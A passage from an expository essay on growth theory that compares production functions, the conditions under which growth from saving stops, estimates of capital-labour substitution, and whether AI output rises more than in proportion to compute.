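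### Robots as extra workers

A second group of models adds robots that can do anything a worker can. Erling Steigum in 2011 and Klaus Prettner in 2019 both built growth models around robot capital of this kind. Prettner's production function is

Y = M^α (L+R)^(1−α),

where M is ordinary machinery and R is robots. The term L+R makes robots perfect substitutes for people, while machinery and workers (human or robot) remain imperfect substitutes.

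What this implies for total capital, K = M+R, depends on how investors divide it. When capital is scarce they buy only machinery, and the function is Cobb-Douglas. They start buying robots when K/L passes α/(1−α), which is the robot threshold from the first section with each robot replacing one worker. Beyond that point they keep machinery at a share α of K+L, and output becomes

Y = α^α (1−α)^(1−α) · (K+L).

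If α is one third, this is about 0.53(K+L), and it applies once there is more than half a unit of capital per worker. Beyond that point, the marginal product of capital is constant at 0.53, and the average product falls towards 0.53 as capital grows, because the workers' contribution becomes a smaller share of output. Without people, output is 0.53K, an AK technology. So even perfect robots give no increasing returns to capital.

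### Technology that removes the need for labour

In a CES function, labour is dispensable if σ happens to be above 1. Peretto and Seater object that this makes long-run growth a matter of luck: the technology for doing without labour is either available free from the start or out of reach whatever people spend on research. In their model, firms pay to change the exponents of a Cobb-Douglas function:

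Y = A·K^a L^(1−a).

Output is AL when a=0, where capital is useless, and AK when a=1, where labour is useless. Research raises the highest value of a that a firm can use. The economy starts with no capital and no knowledge of how to use it. Depending on its saving rate and technology, it either approaches AK or stops at some a below 1.

A firm doesn't lose its old methods when it learns new ones, so it can run a plant that uses only labour alongside one that uses the highest a. Suppose A is 1, the highest a is 0.5 and there are 100 workers. With 100 units of capital, the firm produces the most by putting 25 workers in the advanced plant, where they make 50 units of output, and 75 in the other, where they make 75. Total output is 125. Without capital it would be 100, and without workers it would be zero. Production therefore requires labour but not capital, which a CES function can't represent.

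### The functions compared

In the table, "diminishing" means output rises less than proportionally with capital when labour is fixed. The entries for the spillover model use a power function like the example above, with knowledge as the capital and labour as an essential input.

| Production function | Is F(0,L) zero? | Is F(K,0) zero? | Returns to capital alone | Returns to scale | Where increasing returns enter |
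|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, and CES with σ below 1 | Yes | Yes | Diminishing | Constant | Nowhere |
| CES with σ above 1 | No | No | Diminishing | Constant | Nowhere |
| AK | Yes | No | Constant | Constant | Nowhere |
| Knowledge spillovers (1986) | Yes | Yes | Diminishing for a firm, increasing for the economy | Constant for a firm, increasing for the economy | Knowledge shared between firms |
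| Designs (1990 and 1995) | Yes | Yes | Diminishing | Constant for a given set of designs | New designs |
| Tasks, with σ at most 1 and some tasks not automated | No, if workers can still do automated tasks | Yes | Diminishing | Constant | Nowhere in production |
| Robots beside machinery | Yes | No | Diminishing, approaching constant | Constant | Nowhere |
| Choice of exponent a, with a labour-only plant | No | Yes, until a reaches 1 | Diminishing | Constant for a given a | Research that raises a |

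The returns columns are easy to misread when a paper uses amounts per worker. Jones gives the example of K^α(hL)^(1−α), where h is skill per worker. This function has constant returns in K and total skill, hL. Doubling K, L and h quadruples total skill, so output more than doubles and the function can appear to have increasing returns. Finding returns to scale requires writing the function without per-worker quantities.

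### How unusual is a convex Y(K)?

If Y is AI's own output, the table mostly supports a common reading of this literature, which is that Y(0)=0 is a routine assumption, goods production has constant returns to scale, increasing returns come from ideas, and a convex Y(K) for AI alone would be unusual. The stronger claim that an economy produces nothing without capital fails in three of the eight rows, but economists seldom argue about it because no economy is close to zero capital. Automation economists do dispute F(K,0)=0, which also fails in three rows, though not the same three.

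Constant returns to scale are nearly universal once ideas are held fixed. The only exception in the table is the spillover model, whose increasing returns also come from knowledge. Data, another input that matters for AI, can also lead to increasing returns, because any number of firms can use the same data at once. A 2020 article by Jones and Chris Tonetti shows this, as summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

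A convex Y(K) is rarer still. No row has increasing returns to physical capital with technology fixed, and the only row with increasing returns to any kind of capital has them for knowledge, across the whole economy. A convex function for AI hardware therefore departs from standard practice and needs a justification, but this is only weak evidence that the function is wrong. Economists avoid convex technologies partly because these are incompatible with competitive prices, and partly because economists study whole economies, where one firm's fixed costs tend to disappear. Neither reason applies to a single AI developer with market power and large training costs.

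In standard models, a convex curve could also appear in AI data without increasing returns to hardware. Suppose output is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the model running on them, so that doubling the chips doubles output. If a developer quadruples its chips in a year while research doubles the quality of its model, output rises eightfold. Someone who plotted output against chips alone would fit K^1.5, where K is the number of chips. That curve would predict future output well enough as long as chip numbers and model quality kept rising together, but a developer that quadrupled its chips and kept last year's model would get only four times the output.

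## What follows if capital can produce nothing without labour?

If capital can produce nothing without labour, saving alone can't keep income per person growing at a steady rate, because each extra machine eventually adds almost nothing. Irmen and Maussner prove this for production functions with constant returns to scale and positive, diminishing marginal products. If capital can produce alone, growth from saving may continue indefinitely, but only if machines produce enough to replace those that wear out and equip a growing population. An elasticity of substitution above 1 doesn't guarantee that machines will produce this much.

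### The theorem and its proof

With constant returns to scale, output per machine depends only on the ratio of machines to workers. Each of a hundred machines sharing one worker produces as much as a single machine with a hundredth of a worker. Adding capital to a fixed workforce therefore has the same effect on output per machine as removing workers from a fixed stock of capital.

Write k for capital per worker, K/L, and f(k) for output per worker. The average product of capital is then f(k)/k. Now hold capital fixed and let labour shrink to zero. If labour is essential, output shrinks to zero too, and so does output per machine. Since k grows without limit as labour vanishes,

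f(k)/k → 0 as k → ∞.

The marginal product of capital, f′(k), must also fall to zero as capital per worker, k, grows. With constant returns, the marginal product of labour is f(k) − k·f′(k), which is the output per worker that remains after paying for each machine at its marginal product. This is positive by assumption, so f′(k) is less than the average product of capital, f(k)/k. The marginal product therefore lies between zero and an average that falls to zero.

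With the Cobb-Douglas function √(KL) and one worker, the average product of capital is 0.1 at 100 machines and the marginal product is 0.05. At 10,000 machines, they are 0.01 and 0.005. Adding machines can raise output without limit, but saving can only sustain a certain number of machines per worker. If people save 25% of output, and wear and population growth together reduce capital per worker by 6% a year, capital per worker stops growing at about 17 machines.

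In *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, Irmen and Maussner conclude that the standard growth model with essential labour is "a theory of eventual stagnation". This conclusion applies only to growth from saving. Trammell and Korinek point out that developed economies have kept growing because technology makes each worker more productive, by roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

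### What the Inada conditions assume

Economists usually justify the Inada conditions by mathematical convenience. Ken-Ichi Inada gave no economic reason for them, but Irmen and Maussner do. For the two-input functions in their theorem, all four conditions hold exactly when both inputs are essential (output is zero if either is missing) and output grows without limit as either input does. A modeller who adopts the conditions to simplify the algebra therefore also assumes that machines can't produce anything without labour.

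The theorem above explains why marginal products fall to zero. A different argument shows why they are infinite at the other end. As workers are added without limit to a fixed capital stock, capital per worker, k, approaches zero. If output grows without bound, so does output per machine, which is the average product of capital. When capital is essential, f(0)=0, so the average and marginal products have the same limit as k approaches zero. The marginal product of the first machine is therefore infinite too.

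It isn't enough for this that capital is essential. Capital is essential in the function L(1 − e^(−K/L)), but K machines never produce more than K units of output, however many workers run them, and the marginal product of the first machine is 1.

Among CES functions, only Cobb-Douglas meets all four conditions. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, both inputs are essential but each limits what the other can produce, so the first machine has a finite marginal product. When σ is above 1, the first machine has an infinite marginal product, but the marginal product of additional machines does not approach zero.

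### Essential labour, not essential capital

The function bL + aLK/(L+K), in which workers can produce without machines but not the reverse, shows which zero matters. Its marginal product of capital is

a·(L/(L+K))².

Suppose output is bL + aLK/(L+K), where L is labour, K is capital, and a and b are positive. Labour is essential, meaning that output is zero without it, but capital is not. With a=1 and one worker, the marginal product of capital is 0.25 with one machine, 0.01 with nine and 0.0001 with 99, and it approaches zero as more machines are added. Swapping the two inputs gives bK + aLK/(L+K), in which capital is essential and labour is not. The marginal product of capital then never falls below b.

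So neither Y(0)=0 nor F(0,L)=0 has any bearing on whether growth from saving ends. The condition that matters is F(K,0)=0.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Without constant returns to scale, the marginal product of capital need not fall to zero as capital grows, even if capital can produce nothing without labour. Suppose output is (K+√K)·√L, where K is capital and L is labour. Labour is essential and the marginal product of capital diminishes, but with one worker it never falls below 1. The argument that only the ratio of capital to labour matters fails here because doubling both inputs more than doubles output.

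The theorem also assumes that consumer goods and capital goods have the same production function. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines without labour, while consumer goods require both machines and workers in a Cobb-Douglas function. If capital grows by 4% a year and has an exponent of one third in consumer goods, consumption grows by about 1.3% a year with a constant workforce and no new technology. Consumption keeps growing even though all consumer goods require labour. If σ in consumer goods were below 1, the shortage of workers would eventually stop this growth.

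Conversely, growth from saving can end even if machines need no workers. Irmen and Maussner extend their theorem to any number of inputs. If one input is essential, the marginal product of each other input falls to zero as its quantity grows, so machines that need land but no workers still face diminishing returns.

How soon a fixed supply of land limits growth depends on land's share of production. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%. Suppose output is K^0.95·W^0.05, where K is capital and W is one unit of land, and the economy saves 25% of output and loses 6% of its capital to wear each year. With constant technology, capital grows from one unit to about 2.5 trillion before growth stops. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run output growth is 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital's exponent is one third and labour is fixed.

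With three or more inputs, the Inada conditions no longer imply that every input is essential. Irmen and Maussner's counterexample is

X₁^α X₂^(1−α) + X₁^α X₂^β X₃^(1−α−β).

The production function's marginal products all satisfy the Inada conditions, but its first term still yields output when X₃ is zero. If X₃ is labour, the model can produce output without people, even though it looks conventional.

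### When capital can produce alone

With saving rate s, depreciation δ and population growth n, capital per worker grows at the rate

s·f(k)/k − (δ+n).

As k rises, the average product f(k)/k falls towards F(1,0), the output of one unit of capital with no labour, but never below it. Growth therefore continues at a positive rate, without technical progress, if

s·F(1,0) > δ+n.

If s·F(1,0) exceeds δ+n, capital per worker grows in the long run at s·F(1,0) − (δ+n), where s is the saving rate, F(1,0) is the output of one unit of capital without labour, δ is the depreciation rate and n is the growth rate of the workforce. If s·F(1,0) equals δ+n, capital per worker keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If s·F(1,0) is smaller, capital per worker stops growing at a finite level.

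In *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, De La Grandville (2007) recalls an example from Solow's 1956 article in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2 and capital does not depreciate. One machine produces a² without labour, so capital per worker rises forever if the saving rate s is at least n/a², where n is the population growth rate. With a=0.25 and population growth of 1%, the economy has to save at least 16% of its output for this to happen.

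For a CES function, F(1,0) = A·a^(1/ρ), where A is the level of productivity and a is the weight on capital. If a is 0.33, the saving rate s is 25% and δ+n is 6%, one unit of capital has to produce more than 0.06/0.25 = 0.24 by itself. With A = 1, the condition is 0.33^(1/ρ) > 0.24, so ρ has to exceed 0.777 and the elasticity of substitution σ has to exceed about 4.5. With A = 2, 0.33^(1/ρ) only has to exceed 0.12, and the critical σ falls to about 2.1.

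| σ | Long-run growth of capital per worker, A=1 | Long-run growth of capital per worker, A=2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stops | Stops |
| 3 | Stops | 3.5% a year |
| 5 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | 2.3% | 10.5% |

If A is below about 0.73, machines produce too little to sustain their own growth no matter how high σ is, even if they are perfect substitutes for workers.

Capital per worker grows indefinitely only if σ is above a critical value, but the earlier years of growth look much the same just above and just below it. With A=1, capital per worker stops growing at about 8 units when σ=1, at 194 when σ=4 and at 1,900 when σ=4.4. An economy just below the threshold could therefore grow for a very long time before anyone noticed that its growth would end.

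De La Grandville extends the threshold to economies in which technology makes workers more productive at a steady rate g. Income per person then grows at g anyway, and capital can push growth higher only if s·F(1,0) > δ+n+g. With g at 2%, the critical σ rises from 4.5 to about 37 when A=1, and from 2.1 to 2.5 when A=2.

### Why the units matter

The critical σ depends heavily on A, which in a CES function is output per worker when there is one unit of capital per worker. At that point, the capital share of income is a. Both hold for any σ, so the curves for different values of σ all meet there. Changing σ while holding A and a fixed therefore compares economies that have the same output per worker and capital share only at one unit of capital per worker.

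The choice of units determines where that point is. Suppose that one researcher counts capital in single machines and uses σ=2, A=1 and a=0.33. Another, who counts the same capital in sets of a hundred, needs A=15.8 and a=0.83 to get the same output. Now suppose that both raise σ and keep their own A and a fixed. The first finds a critical σ of 4.5. The second finds no critical σ, because a machine working alone never produces more than 0.13. The results differ because the first researcher holds output fixed at one machine per worker and the second at a hundred.

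The remedy is to choose the crossing point deliberately, which economists call normalising the function. De La Grandville uses the normalised form to show that, away from the crossing point, a higher σ always means higher income per person. In applied work, the crossing point is usually an average of real data. Capital's output without labour is then

F(1,0) = (Y₀/K₀)·π^(1/ρ),

where Y₀/K₀ is the average product of capital at the chosen point and π is capital's share of income there. So A=1 describes an economy whose capital is worth one year of output, and A=2 one whose capital is worth six months of output.

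Real economies have much more capital than that. *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) uses data on nine euro-area countries from 1996 to 2020, in which capital averages about 3.6 times annual output and earns roughly a third of income. The average product of capital is therefore about 0.28, and under perfect substitution a unit of capital alone would produce 0.09, well short of the 0.24 in the example. With a saving rate of 25%, growth would continue only if depreciation and population growth together were less than 2.3% a year. To sustain growth, today's capital would have to become more productive or cheaper to build, as well as a better substitute for workers.

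### Beyond the CES function

Real production functions need not have a constant σ. Palivos and Karagiannis (2010), in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, show that the marginal product of capital has a positive floor if σ is above 1 in the limit as capital grows. This condition is sufficient for a floor but not necessary. The floor must still be high enough to satisfy s·F(1,0) > δ+n.

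When σ tends to exactly 1 as capital per worker, k, grows, the marginal product of capital can either fall to zero or stay above a positive level. Suppose that for large k, output per worker is k/ln k in one economy and k + k/ln k in another. σ falls towards 1 in both, and at a million units of capital per worker it is 1.08 in the first and 1.16 in the second. But the marginal product of capital goes to zero in the first and never falls below 1 in the second.

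This borderline case also caused a dispute about the Inada conditions. Barelli and Pessôa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, argued that any function meeting the conditions behaves like Cobb-Douglas at very low and very high capital. Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb–Douglas?*, corrected a step in the proof. They confirmed that σ tends to 1 but showed that this doesn't make the function Cobb-Douglas. In the function k/ln k, for example, capital's share of income approaches 100%, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas function it is fixed below 100%. Alcalá (2014), in *On the relation between regular variation and the asymptotic elasticity of substitution*, identified a class of functions for which the Cobb-Douglas approximation holds.

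Even where the approximation holds, the exponent can differ between the two ends. De la Fonteijne (2015), in *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, works through one of Litina and Palivos's examples, in which output per worker is proportional to

5k^0.2 + 10k^0.4 + 10k^0.6 + 5k^0.8.

Capital's share of income rises from about 20% when capital is scarce to about 80% when it is abundant, even though production requires labour throughout. A rising capital share therefore does not prove that capital can produce output without labour.

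### What do estimates of σ show?

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) are below 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute this fairly high figure to selective publication, comparisons across countries, and methods that leave out the condition linking firms' use of capital to its cost. They estimate that the mean would be 0.3 without these problems.

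Evidence from individual factories is closer to the corrected figure. *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) uses differences in local wages to measure how US manufacturing plants change their mix of capital and labour. Its estimates of the elasticity of substitution are between 0.3 and 0.5.

Economy-wide estimates can be higher than this because customers also switch between products and firms. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that factories that cannot substitute between capital and labour can, under certain conditions, add up to an economy with σ=1. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* surveys the estimates and shows how much they depend on the method. Ernst Berndt found σ of about 1 for the US in 1976, assuming that technical progress favours neither input. Later studies that dropped this assumption found 0.5 to 0.9. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent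 Neiman estimated 1.25 from differences between countries in the price of capital, and Thomas Piketty estimated 1.3 to 1.6. Jerbashian reports that Andrew Glover and Jacob Short, using data similar to Karabarbounis and Neiman's, found that capital and labour are complements and attributed the pair's higher estimate to omitted variables.

If σ is 1 or less at every mix of capital and labour in a CES economy, labour is essential and the theorem applies. Even the higher estimates of σ are well below the growth threshold. The table holds the saving rate at 25%, depreciation plus population growth at 6%, and capital's current share of income at 33%.

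| σ | Growth from saving continues only if capital today is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No amount is low enough |
| 1.25, Karabarbounis and Neiman | 6 days of output |
| 1.6, the top of Piketty's range | 11 weeks of output |
| 2.1 | 6 months of output |
| 4.5 | 1 year of output |
| Perfect substitutes | 16 months of output |

Capital in Jerbashian's sample was worth 3.6 years of output. So with existing capital, growth from saving alone would stop whether σ is 0.3 or 1.6, though the dispute over its value is important for wages and profits.

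### Do estimates from past machines apply to AI?

These estimates do not show that the same holds for AI, because most of the capital behind them is buildings, vehicles and machinery that need operators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that an economy-wide σ combines too many types of capital to be informative about AI, and that it may differ greatly from the σ within a firm or industry. They also object to treating substitution as a fixed property of technology, since it depends partly on how firms organise work.

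Studies that separate the types of capital find differences between them. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) finds that computers, communications equipment and intellectual property such as software are together substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a complement. The implied σ for all capital is below 1 but rising. The paper's 2024 draft put it above 1, which suggests that these economy-wide figures are fragile. Both versions find the split between the two types of capital.

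That split matters because an economy-wide σ below 1 doesn't show that labour is essential when there are several types of capital. Jerbashian's draft first combines labour with computers and software, then combines the result with traditional capital, such as buildings and machinery. A simple version with equal weights uses σ=2 for the inner combination and σ=0.5 for the outer one, so computers can replace labour even though traditional capital strongly complements the two combined. Without workers, output is highest when two thirds of capital is computers and one third is traditional capital, and each unit of capital then produces 0.22 units of output.

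An output of 0.22 is just below the 0.24 needed in the earlier example, but an economy with this much computing equipment would also lose more to wear. In Jerbashian's data, computers and communications equipment lose 20% of their value a year, compared with 3.6% for traditional capital. With two thirds of capital in computers, average wear is about 15%, so at a saving rate of 25% each unit of capital has to produce almost 0.6. But the price of this equipment also fell by 4.6% a year relative to the price of output, so the same saving would buy twice as much of it after about 15 years. That raises A and makes the economy more likely to pass the threshold, even if σ stays the same.

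Models of AI nevertheless borrow the older estimates. *GATE* sets its substitution parameter, ρ, to −0.65 (σ of about 0.6), based on economy-wide estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Its uncertainty range for σ stops at about 0.83, so the inputs are complements in every case. Assuming this is a reasonable reading of the historical record, but it means the model can't be used to test whether AI will change σ.

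Direct evidence on AI is scarce and contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers. When computing power is measured as total research computing, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. When it is measured as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that they are near-perfect complements. Both estimates use the same type of company-by-year data and concern research rather than production in general. Neither the sample nor the method can settle which is right.

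The value of σ can also change as capital accumulates. In the robot economy from the previous section, with an exponent of one third on equipment, σ is exactly 1 until capital reaches half a unit per worker, when firms start building robots. An economist with perfect data from before that point would measure σ=1, conclude that labour is essential, and predict that growth would stop at about 8.5 units of capital per worker. But once firms are building robots, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, and capital per worker eventually grows by about 7% a year.

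## Does AI output rise more than in proportion to capital?

AI output probably rises more than in proportion to capital when the AI works without people, but only while more training still improves the model, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. A developer with twice the chips can train a better model and run twice as many copies of it, so output can more than double. When AI assists people instead, experiments suggest steeply diminishing returns, because extra copies need extra people to use them. Revenue may also grow more slowly than output if prices fall.

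This is a stronger claim than the one about fixed costs. Spreading a fixed training cost over more work raises output per unit of capital only towards a limit, while better training raises that limit.

### Train once, deploy many

Erdil and Besiroglu set out the argument in March 2025, in an article for Epoch AI. A developer uses computing power, or compute, to train a model and then to run it, which researchers call inference. They count both kinds of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. With T for training compute and I for inference compute, Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions about output, f(T,I):

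- For a given model, output is proportional to inference compute, so f(T,I) = g(T)·I. Twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- Training can replace inference at a constant rate c, so f(T,I) = f(T/x, I·x^c) for any x. If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference to produce the same output. If c is 0.5, it needs about three times as much.

Putting x=T into the second assumption turns f(T,I) into f(1, I·T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1)·I·T^c, where g(1) is a constant. Output is therefore proportional to

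I·T^c.

If a developer doubles its chips and keeps the same split between training and inference, both T and I double and output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c). Output is therefore proportional to total compute raised to the power 1+c, so any c above zero gives increasing returns to capital.

| c | Output after doubling compute | Output after a tenfold increase | Best share of compute for training |
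|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.83 times | 32 times | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.14 times | 13 times | 9% |

The last column follows from choosing T and I to maximise I·T^c for a given total, which gives T/I = c.

In Epoch AI's example, c is 1 and a developer starts with 10^26 FLOP for training and the same for inference. Doubling either one alone doubles output, and doubling both quadruples output with twice the total compute.

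Human economies also get increasing returns from shared ideas, but nobody can train one excellent human worker and make a million copies. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that anyone who accepts increasing returns for human economies should accept them more readily for an economy of AI workers.

As with fixed costs, the gain appears only if the extra chips go to existing developers for larger training runs, not to new developers of the same size.

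To show what this implies for growth, Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy in which chips are the only capital and the only product. Chips never wear out, and the economy reinvests everything. With c=1, half of all chips used for training, and both K and T starting at 1, the stock of chips K and the accumulated training compute T follow

dK/dt = ½KT and dT/dt = ½K.

These equations have an exact solution, T = tan(π/4 + t/4) and K = (T²+1)/2. The stock of chips is 1.9 after one period, 6.3 after two and about 400 after three, and it becomes infinite at t=π. No real economy can do that, so one of the assumptions has to fail first. If training stops helping once T reaches 10, for example, K's growth rate stays constant from then on, though it is still very high.

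### Where the trade-off ends

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute only up to a point, and a tiny model can't match a large one however long it runs. Epoch AI reports that even a combination of methods usually allows this trade over only a few orders of magnitude.

This limit alone doesn't stop increasing returns, because a developer can scale up both training and inference without an extreme ratio between them. Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off works only while T is between 1 and 100 times I. A developer starts at T=10 and I=0.1. Running a hundred times as many copies raises I to 10 and multiplies output by a hundred. Then raising T tenfold to 100 and cutting I tenfold to 1 leaves output unchanged. Both kinds of compute are now ten times what they were at the start and output is a hundred times higher, while the ratio has stayed within the permitted range.

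Increasing returns also face a limit that is harder to avoid, because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI notes that a model can't produce an original token (a word or part of one) with less than about one operation. Endless increasing returns would eventually push the computation per token below that minimum. The limit may be far off. If a model uses 10^12 operations per token and c is 1, the developer would have to double training compute about 40 times to reach it. More training will presumably stop helping well before then, and sooner for simple jobs than for difficult ones. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore claim increasing returns only for some number of doublings, which they don't specify.

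### Do twice as many copies do twice as much work?

Developers may soon run a very large number of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents if they run on cheap models. Whether the last million agents are as useful as the first million depends on whether there is separate work for them.

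Doubling the number of agents should double output if they translate different documents, but it won't if they all attempt the same problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. At least one of two attempts then succeeds 19% of the time, rising to 34% with four attempts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. The first doubling raises the success rate by 90%, but the fourth raises it by only 43%.

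Diminishing returns of this kind are easy to add to the argument. If output rises with I^a instead of I, where a is below 1, the same derivation makes it proportional to (I·T^c)^a. The exponent on total compute is now a(1+c), so returns increase only if

c > 1/a − 1.

c has to exceed 0.11 when a=0.9, and 1 when a=0.5. A little duplicated effort is therefore enough to cancel a small c, so the linear assumption matters as much as the trade-off.

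### How large is c?

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, based on its earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute. Some methods use more training to reduce inference, such as training a small model for longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, or using a large model's answers to teach a smaller one. Others use more inference to reduce training, such as having a model reason step by step, search through possible moves, or produce many answers and keep the best. The earlier work looked at reaching a fixed level of performance on particular tasks, which is narrower than the economic output of a whole data centre.

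Falling prices might offer an independent check. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If better training caused the whole fall, c would be large.

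But chips also became cheaper and algorithms improved. In Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI performance fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which suggests that cheaper computing accounts for a fall of about 1.5-fold a year. That leaves an 8.5-fold fall to be explained by more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year for the models studied in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). If the models in the price data followed the same trend, then c depends on the contribution of algorithms as follows.

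| Yearly cost reduction from better algorithms | Implied c |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 3-fold | 0.57 |
| 5-fold | 0.29 |
| 8-fold | 0.03 |

The price data are therefore compatible with almost any c from zero to a little above 1. Uncertainty about the prices widens this range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier study in which prices fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another, and a second study in which they fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold. Prices also include profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after the score is first reached and by 32% a quarter two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

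### Better algorithms look like increasing returns

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives a reason to doubt the top row of that table. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Some of the largest models may have used more.

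If models improved a lot while training compute grew little, output plotted against compute would rise very steeply, even though compute caused almost none of the improvement. Past progress is therefore poor evidence for a high c. It doesn't show that c is low either, because the effect of compute is hard to estimate when compute barely changes.

The same problem affects hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. These figures imply an elasticity of 1.6 if taken at face value, but most of the gap comes from newer chips that suit this work better, so a company that bought more of last year's chips would not get the same result.

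Compute and algorithms may not even be separable, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The technique's measured contribution is 1.1-fold if the developer is imagined to adopt it before scaling up, and 4-fold if after. The technique also changes the returns to compute. Over that range, a 100,000-fold increase in compute with the technique is worth as much as an increase of about 360,000-fold with the old method. So c is specific to a particular set of algorithms and can change when they do.

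The opposite error is also possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep ever larger groups of faster chips busy. If they succeed, outsiders see more compute at constant efficiency and credit the whole improvement to compute.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* ranks the causes differently from Kaplan, calling compute scaling the key to AI progress. But Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the two views are closer than they sound. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so capital can raise output through research as well as through larger training runs. But that takes time and new discoveries, and c doesn't measure it.

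To estimate c cleanly, someone would have to take several models that differ only in training compute and run each on the same paid work with different amounts of inference. Developers are best placed to do this, but Kaplan notes that they rarely publish even their data on pretraining.

### Training compute and the output of workers

Ali Merali's experiments come closer to measuring economic output because they randomly assign people to models trained with different amounts of compute. But a person does the work in each case, so the experiments don't measure c.

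In the earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators 1,800 short tasks, with either no AI or one of 13 models. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time per task by 12.3% and raised grades by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1%. Time per task fell by 21.1% for slower translators, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

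The later experiment covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes. Merali found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time on a task, but the estimate is imprecise (p≈0.31), with a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. The trend by model release date was clearer, with task time falling 8% for each year of newer models.

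| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per task from 10 times the training compute | 12.3% | About 6%, not statistically significant |
| More tasks per hour from doubling training compute | 4% | 2% |
| Exponent on training compute | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If a developer doubles training compute and also serves twice as many translators, total output rises by a factor of 2^1.06, or 2.08, so compute and people together have slightly increasing returns. If the number of translators stays the same, output rises by about 4%, because the extra copies of the model have nobody to work with. In these measurements of office work, capital needs labour, so returns to compute alone diminish steeply.

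Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to algorithms. Merali estimates the effect of compute instead of release date, multiplies it by compute's yearly growth, and subtracts the result from the trend over time, attributing the remainder to algorithms. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so the compute estimate probably includes some algorithmic progress. The estimate is also imprecise, so the true split could be very different.

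The results for AI working alone are more favourable to increasing returns. On the analytical and writing tasks, Merali had experts grade answers that no person had edited. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the average grade by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. But people using the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' answers and made the strong models' answers worse. If a person always handles a model's output before it reaches the customer, the economy may therefore never get the gains from better training that the model could produce alone.

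Both experiments used chat interfaces, and Merali warns that results obtained with limited tool access may understate what models can do in multi-step tasks. The findings are a better guide to AI as an assistant than to current agents.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also find a small role for computing capital, here in producing advances in AI. Their production function gives computing capital an exponent of 0.20 and researchers 0.80, so doubling computing capital alone raises output by 15%. This matches the long-run data, in which computing resources doubled about every two years but papers and patents doubled only every ten. However, they derive the 0.20 from the share of research organisations' income that doesn't go to employees, and they assume constant returns to scale, so their model can't test for increasing returns. It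 also treats human researchers as essential, which would no longer be true if AI could do their work.

### Loss, task success and value

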